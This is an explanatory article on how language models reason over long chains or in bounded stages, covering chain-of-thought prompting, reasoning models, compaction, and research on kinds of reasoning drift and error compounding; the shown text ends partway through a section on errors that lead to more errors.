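# Staged reasoning and single long contexts in language models: how each drifts and what keeps it on course

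## How does staged reasoning differ from one long context?

When a language model works through a long problem in a single context, each new piece of text depends on the task and all the reasoning the model has written so far. Staged reasoning splits the work into bounded stages, each starting from a limited, chosen input, usually the task and a short summary of progress. Developers use both methods, often within one product. The difference matters because a model continues from its own earlier text whether that text is right or wrong.

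### How a model comes to read its own reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. To write, the model predicts one token, appends it to the input and runs again on the longer input. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes this procedure for the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

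A mechanism called attention lets a language model's computation at one position in the text draw on other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced a design in which, during text generation, each position can draw on itself and all earlier positions, while a mask hides later ones. The model's own earlier sentences therefore influence the next token through the same mechanism as the user's question.

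A single long context can be no longer than the model's context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, defines this as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Most of Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens. According to the same page, accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, so a model may not use all of a long piece of reasoning well even when it fits in the window.

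Writing out its reasoning lets a language model do more computation before it answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation in each pass. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attribute part of the models' trouble with long addition and with running code to this limit, since the model had to produce the whole answer in one pass. A chain of thought gives it more passes. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After a sample problem that gave only the answer, the model answered 27. After the same sample with its working written out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and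 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that writing out steps helps because the model can use the intermediate results when it answers. Models that wrote only a row of dots before the answer did about as well as models that wrote no steps, and so did models that gave their reasoning after the answer. The drawback is that a model relies on wrong intermediate results as readily as correct ones.

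A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For mathematics with a known answer, or code with test cases, a program can do the scoring. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out one such procedure in detail. For each question the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

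advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. This kind of reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so an attempt with faulty intermediate steps and a correct answer gets the same reward as a sound one. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to recheck its own steps, often using the word "wait".

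Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains follow a regular pattern. The model defines the goal, breaks the problem down until it reaches an interim answer, and then goes over the problem again, often several times, before settling on a final answer. Some of these later passes only return to formulations the model has already tried.

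All of this happens in one stretch of text. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, write the input at step *t* as the prompt followed by every token generated so far:

*s*<sub>t</sub> = (*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here the *x*'s are the *N* tokens of the prompt and the *y*'s are the tokens the model generates. The model produces its *t*-th token from an input of *N* + *t* − 1 tokens, and only the context window limits that length. If a question has 200 tokens and the chain has 20,000, the model produces its last token from an input of 20,199 tokens, about one per cent of which is the question. Chains of this size are ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

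### The four choices in a staged design

A staged design interrupts this process. The designer has to decide where each stage ends, what to carry into the next one, what to check, and what the model should read afresh.

A stage boundary is the point where one stage ends and the system can check, shorten or discard that stage's output. It may fall after a fixed number of tokens, at the end of a subproblem, or when the context window is nearly full. The carried state is the text that passes to the next stage. It can be the last stretch of the old reasoning, a summary, or a structured record such as a list of variables and their values. A context reset removes earlier reasoning from the model's input, so the next stage cannot read it.

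Checking may be absent, or it may be done by a test suite, a second model or a person. Reading afresh means giving the next stage something that does not depend on the model's own account of its progress. The most common example is the original wording of the task, and another is the current contents of a file the model has been editing. This is called re-grounding, and it covers the task itself and any fact or state that a source outside the model's reasoning has confirmed.

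Designers can choose separately where to cut the reasoning, what to carry over and what to check, and existing methods combine these choices differently. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model solves a list of subproblems in order. The method cuts at each subproblem, carries everything over and checks nothing. Delethink, by Aghajohari and colleagues, cuts at a fixed length and carries over only the question and the last tokens of the previous chunk. Compaction lets an agent, a model that works through tools over many steps, keep working by replacing its long history with a shorter summary.

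Commercial systems also combine features of staged reasoning and a single long context. In OpenAI's example conversation, the system keeps the visible messages from turn to turn but discards the reasoning tokens. During a run of tool calls, however, OpenAI advises developers to pass the reasoning back in so that the model can continue it. Anthropic removes earlier reasoning by default on its older models and keeps it on most of its newer ones. A conversation may therefore contain context resets that the user never sees, and the same conversation may contain none with a different model.

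### Dropping, checking and restating

Three operations at a stage boundary are easy to confuse: dropping old text, checking a result, and restating the task. To see how they differ, suppose a model has to add 3, 4, 5 and 6, one number at a time. It writes 3 + 4 = 7, then 7 + 5 = 13 instead of 12. If the error isn't corrected, the model adds 6 to 13 and gets 19 instead of 18.

Now put a stage boundary just after the slip. The carried state is a running total of 13, with 6 still to add.

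| At the boundary, the system … | The next stage continues from … | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | the task, all the working, total 13 | 19 |
| restates the task | the task again, all the working, total 13 | 19 |
| drops the old working | the task, total 13 | 19 |
| checks the total and corrects it | the task, total 12 | 18 |

Restating the task puts the four numbers back in front of the model, but the total is still 13, and a model that continues from that total still reaches 19. The model could check the total by adding the restated numbers again, but restating the task does not by itself make it do so.

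Dropping the old working removes the line containing the slip but keeps the wrong total, 13, because the next stage needs it to continue. The reset may even make the mistake harder to find. A model with the whole chain in context can still detect that 7 + 5 is not 13, whereas a model that receives only the total has a plausible number and no working to check. Discarding the total as well would clear the error, but the model would then have to start again from 3. That is little work in a sum of four numbers but a great deal in a task that has already taken hours.

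Checking works here because the checker adds 3, 4 and 5 again without relying on the 13, gets 12, and replaces the carried 13 with it. Later steps would still use 13 if the checker only reported the mismatch. Asking the same model whether 13 looks right may not help either, because the model may repeat the slip.

The other two operations are still useful because they address other faults. If the model had lost sight of the task and begun to multiply, a reminder might have corrected it, while a check of the arithmetic could have passed every line. If its context had been full of an abandoned attempt, dropping that text might have helped. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that borrows its framework from control theory, similarly separates storage from checking. According to the survey, written intermediate results make a model's state more persistent but do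 not validate the step from one state to the next.

### From prompts to trained reasoning and back to stages

The written workspace came first. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of long addition, including carries, in what they called a scratchpad. The models trained on problems with up to eight digits and were then tested on problems with nine and ten. Those without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved steadily with size. The researchers hoped that writing each state down as definite tokens would keep small errors from compounding. Doing so does make each state definite, but the tokens can still be wrong. Their experiments on Python code used a context window of only 1,024 tokens.

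Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in January 2022, needed no special training. For most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues put the same eight worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. The method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network); smaller ones wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense. The researchers also read 50 chains from one large model that had ended in wrong answers. In 46% of them, the reasoning was correct except for a minor fault, such as a calculation error or one missing step. A check between steps might have caught these faults, but the method didn't include one.

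In May 2022, Zhou and colleagues introduced least-to-most prompting, in which the model breaks a problem into easier subproblems and then solves them in order, with each answer appended to the prompt for the next. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". With four words, the method reached 94.0% accuracy, against 84.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. With twelve words, the gap widened to 74.0% against 31.8%. Most of the remaining errors came from the model dropping or adding a letter when joining them.

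The advantage shrank when it was less obvious how to divide the problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain-of-thought prompting 60.9%. Least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems but better on those with five or more steps, 45.2% against 39.1%. Almost every problem it failed became solvable once the researchers wrote the decomposition by hand. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding how to divide the problem. The researchers also found that a prompt that taught decomposition in one domain seldom worked in another.

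Trained reasoning appeared to make that decision unnecessary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its model o1, credits reinforcement learning with the model's ability to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change its approach. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with about a tenth for its predecessor, GPT-4o. The model now divided problems into steps within its own chain of thought, without outside direction, and the chains became very long. Late in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a single response could run to 65,536 tokens, 64 times the entire context window in the 2021 Python experiments.

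Starting in 2025, researchers and companies returned to bounded stages, this time for models that already reasoned at length. One motive was to reduce computation, which in a transformer grows with the square of the chain's length. Aghajohari and colleagues designed their fixed-size chunks to avoid this growth. Some researchers also argued that stages make reasoning more reliable. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, derives an exponential loss of direction along any unbroken chain and concludes that long reasoning needs segments, but the proof assumes the decay that produces this result. The idea of dividing work so that no single worker needs to see the whole, called factored cognition, is older than any of these systems.

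Products have returned to stages mostly through compaction. Anthropic recommends it as the primary strategy for long conversations and agent work, and its version automatically summarises the earlier parts. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an item that carries key earlier state and reasoning into the next run in fewer tokens. The item is encrypted and not meant for human readers, so a developer cannot open it between runs to check whether the total inside is 12 or 13.

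## What counts as reasoning drift, and how is it measured?

Reasoning drift occurs when a model's reasoning moves away from the task, its constraints or a correct intermediate result. Researchers use the term for several different failures, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

Suppose a model has to plan a week of shifts for a small team. It could go wrong in at least four ways.

| Kind of failure | In the shift plan | What a researcher needs to measure it |
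|---|---|---|
| Lost constraints | The user rules out Tuesday for Bob, and three messages later the model puts Bob on Tuesday | A list of the conditions and a program that checks the answer against it |
| Lock-in | The model misreads the length of a shift at the start and builds the whole plan on that figure | The reasoning at an early point, and several continuations from there |
| Answer drift | The model finds a valid plan, reconsiders and hands in an invalid one | The answer the model would give at several points in the chain |
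| Incoherence | Ten runs on the same request produce six different invalid plans | Many runs on the same task |

A bad plan can fit in more than one row. Incoherence describes a set of runs rather than a single line of reasoning, so any of the other failures can contribute to it. Two related terms are narrower. Self-conditioning is the rise in a model's error rate that comes from seeing its own earlier errors, and goal drift is an agent's gradual move towards a different objective.

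### Lost constraints

When a conversation adds conditions turn by turn, the system's record of them may become contradictory, so that no answer could satisfy them all. The record may also stay consistent while the answer violates it. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, calls the second failure satisfiable drift and introduces DRIFT-Bench, a benchmark that counts the two failures separately.

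The benchmark has 1,020 problems, of which 816 form the test set. They are logic grids, timetables for five to seven events, and seating plans for six to eight people. Each problem runs for four to ten turns, and each turn adds one to three conditions. The system extracts the new conditions and adds them to a running list, the ledger. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then sorts each turn into one of three classes:

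- Contradiction: no answer could satisfy the ledger.
- Drift: some answer could satisfy the ledger, but the model's answer does not.
- Consistent: the model's answer satisfies the ledger.

Kawada ran four models with public weights, from 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model answered directly, wrote a chain of thought first, or worked with the ledger in its prompt. A fourth method, MUS-Repair, sent faulty answers back for up to two more attempts. If the ledger had become contradictory, the model received a minimal unsatisfiable subset: a set of conditions that conflict, but no longer would if any one were removed. If the ledger was consistent but the answer contradicted it, the model received a general notice of the conflict.

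| Model | Accuracy, best method without repair | Accuracy with repair | Share of drift in the remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 38.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.7% | 68.7% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Only 69 of the 11,366 wrong turns that remained after repair involved a contradictory ledger. Kawada concludes that models rarely contradict themselves after repair feedback but still fail to retain what they have accepted.

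The benchmark's method of generating problems partly explains that ratio. The generator accepts new conditions only if all the conditions so far can hold together, so the ledger can become contradictory only when the system extracts a condition wrongly. Kawada attributes the higher count for Qwen3-32B to overly aggressive extraction. The split covers only the runs with repair because the other methods did not log it.

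The drift does not have to come from forgetting. A model that remembers every condition but cannot find a seating plan that meets them all produces the same record as a model that forgets some. With repair, gpt-oss-120b got 87.2% of scheduling turns right but only 36.3% of seating turns, although the two types of problem ended with similar numbers of conditions. Putting the ledger, a full list of the conditions, in the prompt changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, raising it for two models and lowering it for the other two. If forgetting were the main problem, the ledger should have helped more.

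The decline over a conversation is ambiguous for a similar reason. With repair, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% accuracy at the first turn to 40% at the tenth. A model that met each condition independently with 95% probability would meet two conditions 90% of the time and eighteen conditions 40% of the time, even if it forgot nothing. A cleaner test would present all the accumulated conditions at once in a fresh context. Errors that persisted would be failures to solve the puzzle, and those that disappeared would be lost constraints in the strict sense.

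Repair worked poorly on drift. Qwen3-8B gave a correct answer 4.0% of the time after being told that its answer conflicted with the ledger, compared with 65.5% after being told that its answer was incomplete. gpt-oss-20b gave a correct answer 33.3% of the time after a conflict notice. The conflict notice didn't identify the broken condition, and Kawada proposes a version that would.

### Lock-in

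Lock-in occurs when a model takes a wrong approach early and does not abandon it in later steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "reasoning drift" in this sense in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*. They analysed thousands of reasoning paths and found that models got stuck in flawed patterns, some common across models and others specific to one. To steer a model away from these patterns, they add vectors to its internal activations as it writes. They compute the vectors in advance by contrasting transitions between reasoning steps. Accuracy rose, including on kinds of task they had not used to compute the vectors.

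A more direct way to measure lock-in is to check how often a chain recovers from a bad start. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains for each question from two years of the AIME competition. They cut each chain after its first step, made the model answer immediately, and compared that early answer with the full chain's. One of the models they tested had 7 billion parameters and was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). On the 38 questions this model solved only some of the time, the full chain was correct 79.7% of the time when the early answer was right and 39.7% when it was wrong. The gap was 43 points on the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 points on the easiest.

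Those figures probably overstate lock-in. A sound but unfinished first step counts as wrong if the model can't yet give the answer. Questions also vary in difficulty within each difficulty group, and a harder question makes both the first and last answers more likely to be wrong.

The same researchers ran a second experiment that avoids these problems by altering the opening itself. They took a correct final explanation from the model, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain, followed by the word "Alternatively". They also made an altered version by changing the answer's value by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.8% accuracy from the correct opening and 28.5% from the altered one. The 32-billion-parameter model of the same family reached 100% and 85.8%, and Qwen3-235B reached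 100% and 78.7%. Large models therefore recovered from most such false starts, while some small ones usually didn't.

Liao, Chen and colleagues use the finding to cut computation by up to 70% with no loss of accuracy. They generate many first steps, score them with a reward model (a network trained to rate answers), and continue only the most promising ones. In effect, the method puts a stage boundary and a check after the first step.

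A model may be able to solve a problem even when its chain has locked in to an error. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that errors often begin at a few early transition points, after which each step still follows from the last but the whole is wrong. At these points the model's entropy rises sharply, meaning that it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Other continuations from the same point could still reach the right answer. This suggests testing for lock-in by returning to the suspected turning point and sampling several new continuations. If some succeed, the original chain failed because of the path it happened to take. If all of them fail, the error may have begun earlier, or the problem may be too hard for the model. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chenkang, Yu and colleagues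 (2026) went back and restarted the reasoning, which improved results on competition mathematics and science questions without further training.

Other researchers look inside the network for the point where reasoning goes wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) also places failures near transitions, such as the move from calculation to verification, and detects them as sudden jumps in the model's hidden state. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) defines drift as internal activations approaching a region associated with wrong chains. The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with problems not used to map the region. Some attention heads separated wrong chains from right ones with an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong chain scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5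 is chance and 0.65 is a modest signal. Each chain's score was its highest value at any step, so the result shows that wrong chains tended to come closer to the region at some point, but not that they moved steadily towards it.

### Answer drift

In answer drift, the model reaches a correct answer and later abandons it, whereas a locked-in chain typically never reaches one. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by checking the intermediate answers.

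Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, take that record from the text by searching a chain for phrases in which the model commits to an answer, such as "the answer is 12", and listing the answers in order. A chain shows answer drift if the last answer is wrong and at least one earlier answer is right. If the correct answer is 12, the sequence 15, 12, 15 counts as drift, but 15, 15, 15 does not. The method takes little compute, but it misses any answer that the model did not write down. It also doesn't show whether the model, once it had reached the right answer, was likely to lose it or lost it by bad luck.

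Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define drift with probabilities instead. At step *t* of a chain, they distinguish:

- the commitment, π<sub>t</sub>: the probability that the answer is correct if the model has to stop and answer now
- the verdict, Φ<sub>t</sub>: the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model carries on
- the drift, *b*<sub>t</sub>: the expected change in the commitment over the next step, given everything written so far

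*b*<sub>t</sub> = E[π<sub>t+1</sub> − π<sub>t</sub> | chain so far]

Take a chain whose commitment is 0.8. In the next step the model either confirms its result, which raises the commitment to 0.9, or switches to another method, which lowers it to 0.5. Each happens half the time. The expected commitment after the step is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the drift is −0.1. If the later steps bring no further expected change, the model will end with a correct answer 70% of the time. Stopping now would give a correct answer 80% of the time, a gain of ten percentage points. In general, the gap between commitment and verdict equals the total drift still to come, with its sign reversed:

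π<sub>t</sub> − Φ<sub>t</sub> = −E[*b*<sub>t</sub> + *b*<sub>t+1</sub> + … | chain so far]

The verdict alone cannot reveal this loss. In the example, it is 0.7 before the step and either 0.9 or 0.5 afterwards, which averages 0.7. An exact forecast of the final result already accounts for the likely effects of the remaining steps, so its expected change is always zero. Zhou, Rong and Lin point out that the usual tools for predicting whether a chain will succeed estimate only the verdict. Two chains may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, even though the first chain's current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the second's has a 25% chance. Stopping now would therefore raise the first chain's chance of being correct to 75% and lower the second's to 25%.

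To measure the gap between answering early and continuing to reason, the researchers ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 500 mathematics problems. Every 512 tokens, they made a copy of the reasoning chain answer immediately while the original continued. At 379 points where the copy's answer was first correct, they sampled four new continuations. Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses were concentrated in a small number of problems. In a larger sample, ten of 367 problems produced 40% of the chains that lost an early correct answer.

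They also inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, telling the model that it had made an error and that the answer was some wrong value. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue, almost the same as without the false correction. The same model recovered in only 64.4% of cases in the altered-opening experiment by Liao, Chen and colleagues. That experiment used harder questions, and it also put the wrong value in the working itself, whereas the false correction left the model's own correct working in its context to reread. The comparison fits the earlier point that a model needs access to sound working to find a mistake.

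The fall in accuracy as chains get longer can overstate answer drift, because chains with correct answers may finish sooner. Suppose three of four unfinished chains hold a correct answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin separated this selection effect from real changes in six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains still running had improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of finished chains lowered accuracy by 16.8. In the two models used to test early stopping, even a perfect stopping rule would have gained only about two points. These are small models working on mathematics, so the figures may not hold for agents that act over many hours.

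Lee and colleagues tried to train models not to abandon correct answers. The reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1 gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so when a chain reaches the correct answer and then abandons it, training penalises even the steps that led to that answer. Their method, DASH, divides the chain at each intermediate answer, then rewards the stretches that lead to a correct answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. Added to a strong baseline, DASH raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%. However, it lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5% on the 2025 AIME, where Lee and colleagues report the highest rate of drift.

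### Incoherence

If a model gets the same question 30 times, its errors may repeat or they may scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities with a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance measures how much single answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

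error-incoherence = sum of variance over all questions ÷ sum of error over all questions

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose two models both score 60% on ten multiple-choice questions. Model A always gets the same six right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other four, so its variance and error-incoherence are both zero. Model B gets every question right in 60% of runs and picks one particular wrong option in the other 40%. With squared error, one of the versions the researchers ran, each question contributes a bias² of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and a variance of 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. Model B's error-incoherence is therefore 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.6, although its accuracy and total error are the same as Model A's.

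The researchers applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning. Harder questions tend to draw longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

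Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, so length by itself does not seem to be the cause. Runs that become long without a larger budget therefore differ from runs that are long because the user allowed it. Averaging the answers from several runs also helped, with variance falling in proportion to the number of runs. Averaging suits questions with fixed answers better than actions in the world, which an agent often cannot undo and repeat.

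Critics dispute both the explanation and the name. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the correlation with length but suggests that it may come from the questions, because a long plausible argument can often justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model is writing. Splitting runs by length within a question does not rule this out.

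In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's incoherence ratio does not measure how often a model fails. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost purely incoherent even though it is almost always right. A broken program that always prints the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent, because incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. One of the paper's researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

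Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, raises an objection more relevant to drift, that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. A model may have read the relevant information early on but stopped using it by the time it acts. It may never have looked for information that was one question or one tool call away. Or it may have weighed everything relevant and still chosen badly. To sort the failures, the post proposes repeating the relevant information just before the decision, then offering the model a way to ask for more. Failures that repetition fixes would be lost constraints, those that asking fixes would be failures to investigate, and the rest would be bad judgement.

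The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the incoherence, especially in long runs, but it reports no test of this. The scheme fits agents better than the multiple-choice questions that supply much of the paper's data, because those questions are short and leave little to look up. The small effect of adding the ledger in DRIFT-Bench is also a reason to doubt the prediction, since a model can violate a condition even when every condition is in its context.

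## Why do long chains fail more often than their single steps suggest?

A model that gets 99% of its steps right will fail nearly two thirds of hundred-step tasks if it never corrects a mistake. Many models do worse than this calculation predicts, because their error rate rises as the chain gets longer. Experiments suggest that the rise comes from both the length of the text and the model's own earlier errors, which stay in its context. Self-correction reduces failures, and does so substantially in reasoning models.

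### What constant errors would predict

The simplest account of a long chain makes three assumptions. Every step has the same probability *p* of being correct, an error at one step doesn't change the odds at another, and the model never repairs an error. The probability of completing *n* steps without an error is then

success = *p*<sup>n</sup>

Setting success to a required rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives the horizon length:

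horizon length = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

At 99% per-step accuracy, a chain's success rate falls to 50% at ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. The table gives other values, rounded to the nearest step.

| Per-step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success | Horizon length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude from this formula that halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon length when accuracy is already high. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing on benchmarks made of short questions while the length of task that models can complete is growing quickly.

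Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had used the same reasoning at a debate at New York University in March 2023, where he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. If every token has some chance of taking the answer off course, and no later token can bring it back, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length, and a better model only delays the decline.

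The argument that small error rates compound over long chains assumes that errors are permanent. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens per problem and solves 78% of the problems. If every wrong token were fatal, the model could average only about one error per 80,000 tokens. Reasoning models make false starts and slips far more often and still reach correct answers, so many of their errors are not fatal.

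Correcting errors can greatly increase a model's horizon length. If a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten before they do damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its horizon length is then 693 steps instead of 69.

Liao's proof that unbroken chains lose direction leaves out correction too. It defines a model's decision advantage as the probability of the right conclusion, given the model's internal state, minus the probability of its negation. If this advantage starts at ρ<sub>0</sub> and shrinks at a rate γ per step, it falls below a chosen threshold τ after a critical length:

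critical length = ln(ρ<sub>0</sub> ÷ τ) ÷ γ

With a starting advantage of 0.8, a threshold of 0.2 and a rate of 0.01, the critical length is about 139 steps. But the proof covers only chains that never backtrack and receive no outside information that could resolve the accumulated uncertainty. Whether real chains behave this way depends on how well models recover from errors.

### How well reasoning models recover

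In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured how well nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recover from changes to their chains of thought. They cut each chain at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, altered the text there, and had the same model continue eight times. Some alterations added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, some inserted random characters or a Wikipedia paragraph, and others only reworded the reasoning. A model passed if at least five of its eight continuations reached the correct answer.

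Most of the models recovered almost every time, whatever the alteration. Early disturbances did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. The researchers also tested logic problems, inserting up to five wrong steps with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them.

| Model | Accuracy after 1 wrong step | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
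| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

If errors were permanent, a single wrong step would have ruined nearly all of these chains. The losses also grew more slowly than a constant rate would predict. At the rate set by the first inserted step, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy would have fallen to 74% after five, instead of 84.9%. One likely reason is that some problems are more easily disrupted by an error than others. The first wrong step spoils the answers to those problems, and the model can recover more easily on the rest.

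Several features of the experiment favour recovery. It used only problems that all nine models had already solved. A different model wrote the wrong steps, so they may have stood out more than a model's own errors would. A model's own errors may also be harder for it to catch because they come from the same tendencies it uses to check its work. On the other hand, a model may fail a problem it once solved even without the inserted steps, so those steps did not cause every failure.

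Small models recovered much better in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues than in the altered-opening experiment by Liao, Chen and colleagues, which used harder questions and put the false working at the start of the chain. In the von Recum experiment, the wrong step came after some of the model's own sound reasoning. Earlier disturbances left less of this reasoning to fall back on and did more harm.

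Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. In undisturbed chains, a classifier marked about 15% of sentences as doubting the reasoning so far. This share jumped immediately after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing lowered it instead. The paraphrased text contained few expressions of doubt, the models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than with any other alteration, even though the meaning had not changed. Staged designs that pass on a rewritten account of the reasoning may carry the same risk, because a tidy rewrite may remove the expressions of doubt that prompt a model to check.

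Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration helped in most cases. On the logic problems, it raised the pass rate by about 20 percentage points when the alteration was the opening of an unrelated chain placed early. For inserted wrong steps, the gain was less than one point.

Recovery also depends on which model continues. QwQ-32B passed 97.1% of the time when it took over a disturbed chain from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model passed only 67.1% of the time when it took over from QwQ-32B, hardly better than the 65.3% it managed with its own chains. Sound earlier reasoning therefore did little to help a model that could not spot the fault.

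Reasoning models are better than older models at spotting errors, though the gain varies by task. On a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a finished chain, QwQ-32B found it in 90.3% of multi-step arithmetic problems, against 44.0% for GPT-4. On word sorting, QwQ-32B scored 53.2% and GPT-4 scored 35.0%.

Correcting errors also makes chains longer. After a wrong step was inserted, eight of the nine models wrote chains 9% to 32% longer than before, and the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened chains by 53% to 665%. A model can therefore reach the right answer and still have a much longer context to work from.

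### Errors that lead to more errors

The constant-error formula also assumes that one error does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge, so that failures come from carrying out the steps. The prompt pairs each of 100 five-letter words with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user supplies a word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

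The researchers scored each update by whether it correctly changed the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total after both words should be 57, but the model has written 60. The next word, "doubt", is worth −64. If the model now writes −4, the update counts as correct, even though the true total is −7. A fall in this score therefore means the model is making new errors, not merely carrying an old one forward.

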